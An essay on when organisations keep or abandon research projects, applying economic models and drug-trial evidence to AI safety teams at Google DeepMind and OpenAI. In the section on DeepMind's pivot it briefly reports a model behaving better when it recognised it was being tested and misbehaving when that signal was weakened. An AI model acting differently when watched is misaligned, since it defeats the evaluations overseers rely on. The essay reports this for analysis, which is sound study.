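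In other ways, a team inside a company is in a weaker position than a startup. It depends mostly on staff and computing time, which the company can move to other work at any time. No outside investor values the project, so whether it continues depends on what senior managers think of it. The company also can't bind itself to fund the next stage. Pipewright could have sued its fund over an unpaid tranche, but a research team usually has no such contract with its employer.

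### What a second job does to effort

*Entrepreneurship in Equilibrium* (Gromb and Scharfstein, 2002) compares a startup with a similar project inside an established firm. At first nobody, including the project's manager, knows whether she is good. By the time the project succeeds or fails, her employer has found out. If she is good but the project fails, an established firm can give her another project. A startup's investor has no other job for her, so she must look for work with employers who know less about her.

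Her effort affects the project only if she is good. Let β be the chance that she is good, X the value of a success, and c a measure of how costly effort is to her. Let D be the extra value the firm and the manager create together when a good manager takes the second job instead of an outsider. Under the best contract for the investor, a good manager's chance of success is

βX / 2c in a startup, and β(X − D) / 2c inside a firm.

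The manager tries less hard inside the firm because she loses less if she fails. Suppose β is one half, c is $10 million, and D is $6 million, and she and the firm would split D equally. An outsider in the second job would be worth $2 million on average.

| | Startup | Inside a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Good manager's chance of success, if success is worth $20 million | 50% | 35% |
| Investor's average profit | $4.5 million | $4.7 million |
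| Good manager's chance of success, if success is worth $30 million | 75% | 60% |
| Investor's average profit | $7.6 million | $7.1 million |

With the smaller prize, the investor gains more from keeping good people than it loses from their reduced effort. With the larger prize, the firm would earn more, matching the startup's $7.6 million, if it could convince people that it would dismiss anyone whose project failed. But nobody would believe this, because the firm gains by keeping a manager it knows to be good.

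The model leaves out the decision about whether to continue because it assumes that everyone can see when a project has failed. In research, the team often knows first, and a safe job also makes it easier for them to admit failure.

### Companies with one drug and companies with many

Evidence from drug development suggests that people with nothing else to work on keep their projects going for too long. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared small companies that had not yet developed a successful drug with large, established ones. It covered 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded companies. Phase I trials mainly check whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients.

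The small companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III and win approval. If these companies had started with worse drugs but applied the same standard, we would expect them to have dropped more drugs after Phase I.

The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, whose managers could pay for the next trial without raising money. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, but more willing to drop a weak one when they had several in development.

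A lower success rate doesn't prove that the extra trials were wasted. Suppose large companies take 40 of 100 drugs to Phase II and win approval for 10, while small companies take 70 of 100 similar drugs and win approval for 12. The small companies have a lower success rate, 17 percent against 25, but two more approved drugs. Their 30 extra trials were worthwhile if an approved drug is worth more than the cost of 15 such trials plus the later costs. Large companies may also drop drugs that would have worked. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 American drug projects, notes that companies choose which compounds to test based on expected profits as well as technical promise.

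A bad result threatens every job at a nonprofit built around one safety agenda, as it would at a company with only one drug. A laboratory with ten agendas can drop one and keep the people who worked on it. A funder might therefore expect the nonprofit to interpret an ambiguous result more generously than the laboratory would.

The comparison has limits. Few safety agendas face a test as clear as a drug trial, which measures effects on patients and lets a regulator decide whether the drug works. A laboratory may also drop a sound agenda because the work doesn't help its products. If several laboratories do so for the same reason, a nonprofit that persists with the agenda could be the only organization still working on it.

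### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

The best-documented case of a laboratory cutting back a line of safety research concerns sparse autoencoders. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, use these tools to break a model's internal activity into features. They hoped each feature would match a single concept the model uses. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

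In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of that team, reported a test of whether the tools were useful in practice. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers compared the tools with a linear probe, a basic classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's raw activity. They trained both methods on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected classifiers built on a few features to handle the unfamiliar examples better because those classifiers would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

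The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A score of 1 means it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. A classifier using a single feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers also retrained the autoencoders on chat data, in case the originals had missed features specific to conversation, but this closed only about half the gap.

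The autoencoders did help reveal that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers removed such clues, which probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the autoencoders were.

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results alone did not justify a change of direction. They also relied on other groups' negative results in detecting concepts, removing knowledge from models and steering models' behaviour. The team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It turned to other questions, such as how to interpret models deliberately trained to deceive. The team said it might return to the basic research if someone made significant progress on the method's core problems or if the team found an especially important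 and tractable direction.

One reader objected to the test, arguing that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when people already know which concept they want and have clean examples of it. Autoencoders are meant to find concepts nobody has thought to look for, so a fairer test might measure how well they predict what the model will do. Another reader pointed to cases where clean examples are unavailable. For instance, if people know that a classifier relies on gender, interpretability tools may be able to remove that influence without examples that isolate gender. A team member doubted that this problem would arise often in practice.

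Smith and colleagues partly conceded the first objection, saying that in hindsight they were unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have won. If a perfect autoencoder could also fail the test, one failure is weak evidence against autoencoders, and the decision depends more on the other studies.

One of those studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods achieved similar results even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, though it didn't rule out other uses. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, early successes kept disappearing when the researchers worked harder on the simple methods. The study isn't fully independent evidence, because two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind post. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), published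 after the decision, also found weaknesses in autoencoders. The researchers built artificial data in which they knew the true features, and autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them.

The team may have cut back too late. It had spent much of 2024 on the method, and in its late-2025 account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it admitted to "significant tactical errors". For months the researchers had measured how accurately autoencoders reproduced a model's activity with few features. The measurements improved, but nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful, so these interim results, though honestly reported, could not have shown that the team should stop.

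### From one method to a whole research programme

By late 2025 the same team had made a larger change, giving up near-complete reverse-engineering of AI models as its main aim and turning to problems it could test on current models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic as an example. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than a simpler technique.

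The team had less direct evidence for this change than for its decision on autoencoders. It had no experiment showing that reverse-engineering would fail, and it accepts that more time and money might make the ambitious goal achievable. Its argument depends partly on how soon very powerful AI will arrive, since work that takes ten years to produce results is worth less if the danger comes in three.

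The team also adopted rules that resemble staged financing. Its researchers try to get a good indication within two weeks of whether a new direction is working, and drop it if they see no promising results. At the end of an exploratory period, they look for a task on which their insight makes a measurable difference. If they can't find one, the team advises extending the period only once, with a new time limit, and ideally discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

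Critics worry that such rules will eliminate the most valuable research. One commenter argued that people can rarely predict what a major scientific discovery will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton planning around results he expected within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who try both to understand models and to improve a score will end up working only on the score. The team replies that some of the field should still do open-ended work, that its own members disagree about how much, and that researchers can continue after two weeks if they deliberately choose to.

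Suppose, as an invented example, that a team has 100 ideas, 5 of which would succeed after a year's work each. Only 2 of those 5 would show promise within two weeks, as would about 10 percent of the ideas that would fail. Pursuing all 100 takes 5,200 researcher-weeks and yields 5 successes. If the team instead drops every idea that shows no promise after two weeks, it can try about 670 ideas in the same time and get 13 successes. Dropping ideas early is therefore better unless successes that show no early promise are worth nearly four times as much as those that do, or the team runs out of good ideas to try.

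Skilled researchers may also need less structure. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores freely and uses measurable tasks mostly to check its conclusions at the end. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could copy its approach.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. The announcement described the planned work but set no interim milestones. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

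Six sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received the promised computing power. It got a much smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, executives routinely refused.

The promise was also hard to enforce because it was vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, that amount would not have clearly broken the promise after ten months.

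The available evidence suggests that the team ended because of company priorities and a conflict among OpenAI's leaders, not because of the team's results. OpenAI cited no failed experiment, and more than three years of the planned four remained. In December 2023, the team had published work on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Leike wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

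Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. This change of method could be a sound research judgment, and the DeepMind team later made a similar argument. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that placing the researchers in the wider research division might help, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

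Results could not have settled the question fairly anyway. In Bergemann and Hege's model of a search, when a founder diverts money, no search takes place, so the money can't produce evidence against the project. Similarly, a team that never gets the computing power for its main experiments learns little about whether its ideas work. Managers who withhold resources therefore have little basis for later citing thin results against the team's ideas.

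Moving staff to other projects also works only if they agree to stay. Fortune (2024) lists eight more safety researchers who left OpenAI, including cofounder John Schulman. In Gromb and Scharfstein's model, the main benefit of redeployment is that a company can use what it has learned about its staff's abilities, and it loses this benefit when they leave.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026, but less is publicly known about these changes. In July it merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported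 change as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't be sure whether OpenAI ended any safety work or, if it did, why.

### Telling evidence from commercial pressure

A decision based on evidence should follow a test that could have supported the opposite decision. The DeepMind researchers expected autoencoders to perform better than the alternative, published the comparison when they performed worse, and said what might justify returning to them. Outsiders can examine each of these steps. A company that publishes nothing may still have good reasons for its decision, but outsiders can't check them.

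Where the staff and computing power went can also help explain why a project ended. If they moved to another safety question, the company may have found a better way to pursue the same goal. If they went to a product launch, commercial pressure is a likelier explanation, especially if the project had passed its tests or never received the resources to run them.

A single decision can still be hard to interpret, because evidence and commercial interest may favour the same choice. Smith and colleagues noted that linear probes could cheaply monitor today's models for unsafe behaviour, which makes probes attractive to a company selling those models. The company might therefore have welcomed the switch to probes even if the tests had been less clear.

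A record of many decisions would be more informative. Suppose a laboratory has reviewed 40 safety projects, ten of each kind below.

| | Continued after a good result | Continued after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for current products | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Not useful for current products | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In this invented record, two or three more projects out of ten continue when their results are good, and five or six more continue when they are useful for products. Commercial value seems to matter about twice as much as evidence. The comparison would be fair only if people outside the product teams had rated each project's results and usefulness before the decision. They would also have to allow for the possibility that work useful for today's products does more for safety too. A company that reviews computing budgets every quarter, as OpenAI did, already makes regular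 decisions it could record this way.
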